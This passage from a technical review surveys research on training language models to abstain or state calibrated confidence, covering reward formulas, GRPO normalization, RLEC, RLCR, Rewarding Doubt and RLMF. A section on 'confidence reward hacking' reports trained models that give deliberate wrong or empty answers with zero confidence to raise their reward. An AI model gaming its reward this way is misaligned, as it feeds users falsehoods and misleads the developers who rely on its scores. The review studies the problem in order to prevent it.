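They conclude that 0 is the best reward (r) for abstaining, but this depends on how they score the models. Their truthfulness score is correct answers minus errors, which matches r = 0 because it subtracts 1 for each error and gives nothing for abstaining. If each error subtracts 3 instead, the model trained with r = 0.5 scores higher.

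### When the model never tries abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied r on two smaller models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. They used GRPO and questions from MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. They tested on about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points could be chance.

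| Reward for abstaining (r) | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The thresholds help explain why Granite stopped answering and Qwen did not. A model that cannot tell which of its answers are right earns the most reward by answering everything if its overall accuracy is above the threshold, and nothing if it is below. Before training, without the fifth option, Granite got 47% of the questions right, below the thresholds in the last two rows. Qwen got 67.5%, just above the highest threshold. A developer should therefore check a model's accuracy before choosing the reward, because a threshold above that accuracy favors abstaining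 on everything if the model is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The loss of accuracy from moderate abstention rewards isn't negligible, though Jha and colleagues describe it as not severe. Compared with the untrained model given the same five options, Qwen trained with r = 0.3 lost about one correct answer for every error it avoided. That is worthwhile only if an error does at least as much harm as a correct answer does good.

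Open-ended questions were more difficult. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the untrained Granite said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of responses, even though the prompt asked it to abstain if it wasn't certain. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so the reward for abstaining almost never applied. After training with r = −0.25, the model never abstained. Its error rate fell from 54% to 34% because it got more problems right.

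The remedy was a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Jha and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which answers to replace with "I don't know". One replaced 30% of answers at random, and the other, based on R-Tuning, replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. After reinforcement learning with r = −0.5, the random version answered 35% of the problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. The R-Tuning version did worse, answering 21% correctly and 34% incorrectly. Jha and colleagues think this is because about 60% of its responses were "I don't know" after supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning couldn't correct this.

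Training on random labels doesn't teach a model when to abstain, as Kang and colleagues found, but it does make the model abstain sometimes, which gives reinforcement learning some abstentions to reward or penalize. The version without supervised fine-tuning got 66% of the problems right. The version trained on random labels got 31 percentage points fewer right and made 8 points fewer errors, so it would be the better model only with an error penalty of about 4 or more. Jha and colleagues suggest that replacing 10 to 20% of the answers might do less damage.

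### One model for each penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) keeps the reward for abstaining at 0 and varies the penalty for errors. Its method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty.

They first tested whether instructions alone would be enough by giving eleven frontier models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with stated error penalties of up to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues found that models responded more to stated penalties on SimpleQA, possibly because SimpleQA tests recall, whereas a model can usually reason its way to some answer on a mathematics problem.

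In a controlled test, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty for errors, the model solved 84% of the puzzles and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%, and the remaining 3% were errors or badly formatted responses. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

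Penalties of 10 and 20 correspond to thresholds of 91% and 95%, both higher than the model's original accuracy. With a penalty of 10, the model also nearly stopped answering. About 80 steps into training, it was abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300, it abstained on only 10% of them but still on more than 95% of the hard ones. The model seems to have passed through a stage of abstaining on almost every puzzle before it learned to tell the two kinds apart.

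The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH. The table shows three of the five models, again with scores per hundred questions.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 60 | 35 |

A small penalty of 1 reduced errors by 5 percentage points and correct answers by only 1 point. Raising the penalty to 10 reduced errors by a further 3.5 points but correct answers by about 25 points, so the increase makes sense only if an error is at least seven times as bad as a correct answer is good. The researchers chose which version of each model to keep using scores on the same problems, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new problems.

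Mohamadi and colleagues suggest using the models in sequence. Each question goes to the most cautious model first and moves on to the next one after each abstention. On MATH, four models with penalties of 10, 5, 2 and 1 got 88.5% of the problems right and 6.9% wrong, using about 1.5 queries per problem. The model with a penalty of 1 got nearly the same results on its own. Adding the model with no penalty raised correct answers to 90.0%, but also raised errors to 10.0%.

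They also tried asking the same model again whenever it abstained. On the logic puzzles, with up to 64 attempts, the model with a penalty of 1 went from 77.5% correct to 92.5%. Errors rose to about 7%, so asking again loses some of the reliability gained in training.

### Why one model ignored the stated threshold

Training a separate model for every level of risk is expensive. Stating the threshold in the prompt and training one model to follow it would be simpler. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH by picking one of the five penalties at random for each training problem and including it in the prompt. Between the lowest and highest penalties, the model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better.

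Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had even less success in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, explicit risk thresholding, picks a random threshold t between 0 and 1 for each training problem and states it in the prompt, along with the matching error penalty, t/(1 − t). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO. The error rate fell over the 60 training steps they show, but the threshold in the prompt barely affected how often the model abstained. The model refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. They attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds at once, and turned to methods in which the model states its confidence.

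*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) reproduced the failure in a longer run and traced it to GRPO's formula for advantages. The penalty for an error is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. For a group of eight responses, two right and six wrong, the table shows the advantages of right and wrong answers with and without division by the standard deviation.

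| Threshold | Rewards: right / wrong | Standard GRPO: right / wrong | Subtracting the average only: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 / −1 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 1.5 / −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 / −9 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 7.5 / −2.5 |

The average reward is −0.5 in the first row and −6.5 in the second, and the standard deviations are 0.87 and 4.33. Dividing by the standard deviations cancels the difference in penalties, so the model learns the same thing from both groups. This happens in any group with only two different rewards.

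This affects the decision to abstain, as in a group of two responses where one is an answer and the other is "I don't know". With standard GRPO, the answer has an advantage of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, whatever the threshold. Its average advantage is 2q − 1, so training favors answering whenever q is above 50%, even if the prompt sets a threshold of 90%. If GRPO only subtracts the average reward, a right answer has an advantage of ½ and a wrong one has −λ/2. The average advantage is then (q − λ(1 − q))/2, which is positive exactly when q is above the stated threshold. For q = 0.8 and a threshold of 90%, answering has an average advantage of 0.6 with standard GRPO and −0.5 with the other version.

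Groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions do keep some information about the threshold. In the earlier example with two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", the advantage of abstaining is 0.44 at t = 0.5 and 1.15 at t = 0.9. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 did not fix the problem.

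This is a convincing account of why explicit risk thresholding failed, though it may not explain every weak result. Wei, Yang and colleagues divided by the standard deviation and still changed how often a model abstained by changing the reward. They kept the reward fixed within each run, so the weaker signal from mixed groups could add up over time. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO without that division for their logic puzzles. If they also used it on MATH, something else must have caused the weak response to penalties in the prompt.

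### A bounded reward

Removing the division can also make training unstable. The penalty t/(1 − t) has no upper limit (it is 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99), so a few groups with very high thresholds can dominate the updates.

RLEC, the method that He and colleagues propose, therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b. The reward is

- (1 − t)^b for a correct answer
- 0 for an abstention
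- −t(1 − t)^(b−1) for an error

When b = 0, these are the original rewards. When b = 1, a correct answer earns 1 − t and an error earns −t, so no penalty is greater than 1. The expected reward for answering is (1 − t)^(b−1) × (q − t), which is positive whenever q > t. Changing b therefore changes the strength of the training signal but not the best decision.

The table shows the advantages for the group with two right answers and six wrong ones.

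| b | t = 0.5: right / wrong | t = 0.9: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 / −0.5 | 7.5 / −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 / −0.35 | 2.37 / −0.79 |
| 1 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.75 / −0.25 |

At b = 1, the threshold no longer affects the advantages in groups without abstentions, because the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer is always 1. It still affects groups with abstentions, but the signal is weaker than before. RLEC therefore raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the model gets a strong signal about thresholds at the start and smaller, steadier updates towards the end.

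He and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately. When they either restored the division by the standard deviation or fixed b at 1, the model again abstained about equally often at every threshold. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the thresholds early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 0.5, it took about 400 steps to distinguish them.

The case for removing the division is stronger than the case for the schedule. In the final tests, the models with b fixed at 0 or 0.5 met their targets slightly better than the model with the schedule. The model with the schedule was more accurate when it had to answer every question, at 46.6% compared with 45.7% and 45.8% for the other two. He et al. trained only one model per setting, so these differences could easily be chance.

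### How closely accuracy follows the target

For the main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, which come with paragraphs of text. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the text did not always contain the answer. The prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence was at least a target, which ranged from 0 to 0.9.

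On eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the RLEC model's average abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when answering from about 68% to 81%. The model answered roughly 55% of all questions correctly and 26% incorrectly at the lower target, and 41% correctly and 10% incorrectly at the higher one. Models trained with a right-or-wrong reward, TruthRL or explicit risk thresholding hardly responded to the target. With a target of 0, the RLEC model got 57.4% of all questions right, compared with 58.2% for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, so it had lost little of its ability to answer.

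The control was also fairly fine-grained. When He and colleagues raised the target in steps of 0.01 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, abstention rose steadily. It kept rising up to a target of 0.95, although no target in training exceeded 0.9.

An average accuracy of 81% is still 9 percentage points below a target of 90%, and accuracy varies widely between benchmarks. He and colleagues measured the shortfall at ten targets from 0 to 0.9, counting it as zero when the model met the target, and averaged the results. The worst possible average is 0.45, for a model that is never right.

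| Benchmark | Accuracy when it must answer | Shortfall with right-or-wrong reward | Shortfall with RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 71% | 0.03 | 0 |
| HotpotQA (questions with text) | 68% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| MMLU-Pro (science subjects) | 67% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 36% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 20% | 0.26 | 0.09 |
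| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 14% | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 5% | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The model met its targets on the benchmarks where it was already accurate and usually missed them on the others. AIME may be an exception, because the measure assigns zero accuracy to a model that answers nothing. Abstaining on every problem at a target of 0.9 would by itself produce a shortfall of 0.09.

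On SimpleQA Verified, RLEC hardly helped. Whatever the target, the model kept answering questions about obscure facts and got nearly all of those answers wrong. He and colleagues also averaged a score over the targets, giving 1 − t points for a correct answer and −t for an error. The average was below zero on both tests of factual recall, so the model would have scored higher by refusing every question. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, had a shortfall of 0.37 on SimpleQA Verified, almost the same as the smaller model's. This may be partly because neither model had practised recalling facts without a text during this training.

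## Training models to state how sure they are

A model trained with RLEC, or with another method that puts a threshold in the prompt, either answers or abstains. A model can instead give every answer with a confidence c, its estimate of the probability q that the answer is correct. The developer or user can choose a threshold afterwards, so one model can serve people who weigh errors differently.

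### Early methods

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had a language model answer a question and then judge whether its answer was true or false. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the words "true" and "false". This method doesn't require any training, but it isn't reliable. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues tested it with Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA questions in *Rewarding Doubt* (2025). The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, and the AUROC was 0.59, which is not much better than chance.

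Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a probability with its answers to arithmetic problems. They based the target probability in each training example on how often GPT-3 got such problems right. They chose arithmetic because the problems that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so the model could not simply copy how people express doubt. The trained model was reasonably well calibrated, even on types of problem absent from its training data.

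Supervised fine-tuning to make a model state its confidence requires a target confidence for every example. As Bani-Harouni and colleagues point out, the model's confidence can only be as good as those targets. Reinforcement learning only requires checking whether each answer was correct.

### RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about the question, answers it, analyses what might be wrong with the answer and then states a confidence between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

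reward = y − (c − y)²

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct. If the model states 90% confidence, it earns 0.99 when the answer is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27. If it states 60%, it earns 0.84 or −0.36, for an average of 0.36. In general, the expected reward is

q² − (c − q)²

The second term is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero when c = q, so honest reporting earns q² on average. The model still benefits from finding better answers, because an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns an average of 0.36, while one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns nothing, even if the model correctly states zero confidence.

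### Rewards that invite deliberate errors

Without the reward for correctness, a model could score well by giving wrong answers and reporting no confidence in them. Under the Brier score alone, a model that honestly reports its probability q of being right earns −q(1 − q) on average. This is highest, at 0, when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and it is much easier to guarantee a wrong answer. Damani and colleagues trained a model with only this reward, applied to the whole response. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

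A reward for correctness prevents this only if it is large enough compared with the penalty for miscalibration. The natural-log score, another proper scoring rule, gives ln(c) for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The table shows the average score for honest reporting under three rewards that each add 1 point for a correct answer.

| Chance of being correct (q) | Correctness − Brier score | Correctness − 2 × Brier score | Correctness + log score |
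|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

With the log score, a model earns a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with zero confidence, than by making an honest attempt whenever that attempt has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Doubling the weight on the Brier score causes the same problem below 50%.

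Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy task. Each problem had five options with unknown probabilities, and the model saw up to five random draws before predicting the next one. It could also give an invalid answer, −1, with zero confidence. Honest predictions usually had a fairly low chance of being correct. After training with the Brier version, Qwen2.5-7B predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. With the log version, it answered −1 almost every time and got 0% right, although its calibration was perfect.

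The log version did not collapse when the researchers trained the same model on HotpotQA, the set of questions with accompanying text. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. They therefore suggested that such a collapse might not occur on many practical datasets.

A study from July 2026 found that it does occur on some. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, use the term "confidence reward hacking" for answering wrongly, or abstaining, with low confidence in order to earn more. They call a reward strictly non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

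- Higher confidence always earns more for a correct answer and less for a wrong one.
- For any answer, stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward.
- With honest reporting, the expected reward always rises as q rises.

RLCR's reward meets all three conditions. If the Brier score has weight k, the third condition holds only when k is at most 1. When k is greater than 1, a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever q is below 1 − 1/k.

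A weak version of the definition allows ties. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward is weakly non-hackable, since a deliberate error never earns more than an honest attempt. But this reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so a reward can be weakly non-hackable without encouraging the model to state its confidence accurately.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a range of rewards. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA in which they removed two of the source texts for each question, so the model sometimes lacked the information it needed.

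| Reward | Deliberate error pays when q is below | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness − Brier score | Never | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier score | 50% | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness + log score | 65% | 20% | 2% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log score | About 1% | 63% | 21% |
| Brier score only | 100% | 0% | 0% |

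As the theory predicts, accuracy fell further when the break-even point was higher. The relative losses were also larger on hard questions, where an honest attempt is less likely to be worthwhile.

On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both the full log score and the double-weighted Brier score reduced accuracy to almost zero. On the original HotpotQA, where the model could get about 65% of the questions right, neither had much effect. The break-even point doesn't explain every result, since the log score reduced accuracy only from 32% to 27% on the hardest problems in BigMath, another mathematics set. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when a model will exploit such a reward.

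"Hackable" therefore means that the model has an incentive to make deliberate errors, which it may not act on in training. The log score with a weight of 0.19 is hackable because a deliberate error would increase the model's reward on questions it has almost no chance of getting right. This did no harm in practice, and a developer can remove the incentive by limiting the model's stated confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5%.

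The term also covers behavior that a user might consider honest. Some of the responses that Tan and colleagues describe are "Unknown" with zero confidence, which would ordinarily count as abstaining. In the toy task, the instructions also allowed the model to answer −1 if it was really unsure. The log reward in effect sets a confidence threshold of 65% that the developer never chose. However, it gives "Unknown" and an invented answer the same score when both have zero confidence, so an application that hides the confidence could show its users deliberate falsehoods.

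A non-hackable reward doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. One of the strictly non-hackable rewards in the study gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. On the easier DeepMath problems, the model trained with this reward got 33% right, while the model trained on correctness alone got 53%.

That reward also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. At q = 0.6, stating 80% lowers the expected reward by 0.077 and stating 40% lowers it by 0.038, whereas under the Brier score either lowers it by 0.04. A model that can't estimate q exactly should therefore lean towards underconfidence. Tan and colleagues ranked several rewards by this bias, from overconfident to underconfident, and found that the trained models mostly fell in the same order. When errors do serious harm, a slight bias towards underconfidence may be useful,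 provided that accuracy doesn't fall.

### Averaging over thresholds

Wu and colleagues arrived at the same reward as RLCR from a different starting point. They first tried putting the threshold t in the prompt. When that failed, they had the model state a confidence c and applied the threshold afterwards. The rule is to give the answer if c is at least t and to abstain otherwise.

For a given threshold, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. Answering then pays exactly when q is above t. Instead of choosing one threshold, they averaged the reward over every t from 0 to 1. If the model states a confidence of c, it answers at all thresholds up to c and abstains at the rest. The abstentions contribute c − c² to the average, so the reward is

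- c + (c − c²) = 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer
- −c + (c − c²) = −c² for a wrong answer

For example, at 80% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.8 from the thresholds at which the model answers and 0.16 from those at which it abstains, for a total of 0.96. A wrong answer earns −0.8 + 0.16 = −0.64. Both totals equal the rewards that RLCR gives.

Stating a confidence worked better than following a threshold in the prompt. This may be because a stated confidence lets each training problem evaluate the model's decisions at all thresholds together, instead of only at the one in the prompt, while the reward stays between −1 and 1.

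The average can give some thresholds more weight than others. Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a reward based on the log score. Tan and colleagues later proved that any weighting of this kind makes the reward at least weakly non-hackable, and strictly non-hackable if every threshold has some weight.

### Holding the answer fixed

Rewarding Doubt, a method by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, uses the log score with no reward for correctness. The model first answers the question, then gives its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and changes only how the model produces the confidence. Since the reward never reinforces one answer over another, the model can't learn to improve its calibration by choosing worse answers.

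The log score penalizes extreme overconfidence much more than the Brier score does. For a wrong answer, raising the stated confidence from 90% to 99% increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. The log penalty has no upper limit, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues keep the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 when they calculate the reward.

The training cannot improve the answers, so it suits a model that is already accurate enough. RLCR, by contrast, trains accuracy and confidence together.

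### Results on the training subjects

The table compares each method with a model without confidence training. For Rewarding Doubt this is the original model, and for the others it is the same model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. Wu and colleagues use a smoothed version of calibration error, which doesn't depend on how the answers are grouped.

| Method, model and test | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
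|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 63.1% → 63.1% | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| Stated confidence (Wu), Qwen3-4B, BeyondAIME | 36.1% → 39.5% | 0.56 → 0.18 | 0.79 → 0.90 |
| Critic value (Wu), Qwen3-4B, BeyondAIME | 36.1% → 38.7% | 0.56 → 0.06 | 0.79 → 0.88 |

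All the methods greatly reduced calibration error with little or no loss of accuracy. BeyondAIME contains only 100 very hard mathematics problems, so the small gains in accuracy there could be due to chance.

The improvement in AUROC varies more, and it matters more for deciding which answers to withhold. RLCR's result on HotpotQA is weaker than its calibration error suggests. A model with 62.1% accuracy that always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR scored 0.21, so most of its improvement over the right-or-wrong model's 0.37 came from lowering average confidence to a realistic level.

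Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a separate classifier, a second 7B model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. On HotpotQA, the classifier did slightly worse than RLCR. On mathematics, it had the same calibration error but a much better AUROC, 0.78 compared with 0.67. RLCR matched that AUROC only after supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. RLCR's main advantage over the classifier is therefore that a developer doesn't have to train and run a second large model.

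Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration comes from the reward, and a smaller part comes from the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its average response became less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Rewarding Doubt worked on other models too, though not always as well. It reduced ECE from 0.28 to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.32 to 0.09 for Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.53 to 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B. AUROC was at least 0.86 for all of them. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested PPO-M and PPO-C, which don't check whether answers are correct. Neither did much better than the original Llama-3-8B on calibration error, and both had a lower AUROC. These results support basing the reward for confidence on whether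 answers are correct.

The critic method takes the confidence from PPO's critic instead of the model's text. The critic learns to predict the reward by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this squared difference is the Brier score, so the critic's prediction at the end of a response estimates q.

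The critic gives developers who already use PPO a confidence estimate without additional training. On BeyondAIME, it had lower calibration error than stated confidence but slightly worse AUROC. Stated confidence did better on both measures on AIME 2024, which is easier. Using the critic means keeping a second network after training, and GRPO doesn't have a critic. The critic also predicts only whether the final answer will be correct, not whether each claim along the way is, which is a limitation for longer answers.

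### Metacognitive feedback

The methods above compare stated confidence with whether the answer is correct. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) compare stated confidence mainly with the model's own confidence, which they estimate by sampling several responses and checking how consistent they are. They call a match between the two "faithful calibration".

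Faithful calibration can conflict with calibration in the usual sense. Suppose a model gives the same wrong birthday in 19 of 20 responses. A faithful model would state about 95% confidence, but a model calibrated in the usual sense would state much less, because its answers to such questions are often wrong. Faithful calibration would still expose errors that vary from one response to the next, because the model would state low confidence in them.

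Their method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), uses a version of GRPO without division by the standard deviation. It works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to a question and states a confidence for each sentence.
2. The main part of the reward measures how closely these confidences match the consistency of the model's responses. Smaller parts cover correctness, ordinary calibration and format.
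3. The model predicts what share of its stated confidences are faithful, and the developer compares this with the actual share.
4. If a response is more faithful than the group's average, training reinforces it more strongly the better the model predicted that share.

The multiplier in step 4 applies to the faithfulness part of the advantage:

multiplier = 2 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If three quarters of the confidences are faithful and the model predicts three quarters, the multiplier is 2. If it predicts one quarter, the multiplier is 1.75. A completely wrong prediction gives a multiplier of 1, which leaves the advantage unchanged.

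Liu and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 PopQA questions and scored faithfulness from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The table shows results on other PopQA questions. "Ordinary" means the same training without the multiplier.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary | RLMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Rewarding faithfulness produced most of the gain, and the multiplier added less. Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, but that figure is the rise in Qwen3-8B's average score across ten tests, nine of which used questions from other datasets. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose by only 9%, from 0.77 to 0.84.

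Greater faithfulness didn't always make a model's confidence more useful for predicting errors. Liu and colleagues measured how well the consistency of each model's responses, rather than its stated confidence, predicted whether its answers were correct. They used the Brier score, for which lower is better. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.33 before training, 0.20 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.26 after RLMF. The RLMF model reported its own consistency more accurately, but that consistency was a worse predictor of whether its answers were correct. For Qwen3-8B, RLMF had the better score, 0.19 compared with 0.26.

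The choice of training questions also affected accuracy. Before training, Liu and colleagues asked the model to rate how well its expressed and internal confidence matched on each question, then used the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over the ten tests was 57% with these questions and 23% with questions picked at random. A developer who uses faithfulness as a reward should therefore watch accuracy closely.

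### Does the number reflect an internal state?

A model could learn to state well-calibrated confidence without examining its own knowledge. It might learn that it usually gets questions about obscure award winners wrong and state 30% confidence for all of them. The reward depends only on the stated number and whether the answer was correct, not on how the model arrived at the number.

Some evidence suggests that trained models use more than simple cues. For example, Lin and colleagues found that the size of the numbers in an arithmetic problem couldn't explain how well GPT-3's stated probabilities worked. GPT-3 also hadn't simply learned to report the uncertainty in its own token probabilities.

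A model's internal activations contain information about whether its answers are correct. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads these activations, to predict correctness. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the probe had an ECE of 0.019 and an AUROC of 0.82. After training with Rewarding Doubt, the model's stated confidence was about as well calibrated and had a higher AUROC, 0.86. Before training, its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.59, so the model had useful information that it wasn't expressing. Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude that training lets the model put this information into words. The similar results are consistent with that, but they don't prove that the probe and the stated confidence rely on the same information.

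Token probabilities aren't a satisfactory measure of a reasoning model's internal confidence. Damani and colleagues averaged the probabilities that a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward gave to the tokens in its final answer. On HotpotQA, this average ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, but it was far too high, with an ECE of 0.36. They attribute the overconfidence to the model usually settling on an answer while it reasons, so by the time it writes the answer down, its tokens have probabilities near 1.

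The written analysis may not explain how the model chose its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues tested whether the analysis contained useful information by training classifiers to predict correctness, either from RLCR's responses with the stated confidence removed or from responses without an analysis. Small classifiers did better with the analysis, but a 7B classifier did equally well without it. This suggests that the analysis makes some signs of error easier to find, but it doesn't show that the model uses those signs to choose its confidence.

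A model's stated confidence can also be tested for consistency. If only one answer to a question can be correct, the model's confidences in different answers should total no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers per question and found that the totals for the model trained with RLCR were close to 100% on HotpotQA. Its confidence in a single answer also changed little when it wrote the analysis again. On subjects absent from its training, the totals were often above 100% because the model gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

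If a developer uses a model only on subjects covered in training, it may not matter whether the model's stated confidence comes from self-assessment or learned patterns, as long as it predicts errors. The source matters more on new subjects, where patterns learned from one set of questions may no longer hold.

### Turning confidence into a decision

Stating a confidence level doesn't reduce the error rate by itself. The RLCR model answers every HotpotQA question and gets about 38% of them wrong. The developer's software, the user or the model still has to decide which answers are good enough to use.

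Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 300 questions, 100 each at 90%, 60% and 20% confidence. Software then withholds every answer whose confidence is below the threshold that matches the error penalty.

| Error penalty λ | Threshold t | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 170 | 130 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 75% | 90 | 10 | 200 |

The same model produces all three rows, whereas Reinforced Hesitation needs a separate model for each penalty. If the model had stated 90% for the middle group too, the software would have shown those answers at the 75% threshold. It would then have shown 150 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, and the score at a penalty of 3 would have fallen from 60 to 0. How well the rule works depends on the model's calibration near the threshold, which average calibration error doesn't show.

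Wu and colleagues tested this kind of rule on BeyondAIME with a threshold of 50%. With the stated-confidence model, the rule kept a correct answer or withheld a wrong one for 78% of responses. With the model trained on a right-or-wrong reward, the figure was 39%, hardly more than that model's accuracy, because its confidence was too high for the rule to withhold many of its errors.

Software can also use a model's stated confidence to choose between its answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and counted each as a vote for its answer, weighted by its stated confidence. This method chose the correct answer more often than a simple majority vote, though sampling several responses takes more compute than answering once.

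If the decision is left to users, they need to see and understand the model's confidence. A chatbot that calculates a confidence of 30% but displays only a fluent answer still states a falsehood confidently when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues add a second step, in which another language model rewrites the response with hedges that match the confidence of each sentence. In their human evaluation, people judged this wording more natural and more helpful than that of an earlier fine-tuning method in at least 95% of comparisons. The evaluation did not test whether the wording led people to reject more false answers.

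## Training models to answer from retrieved sources

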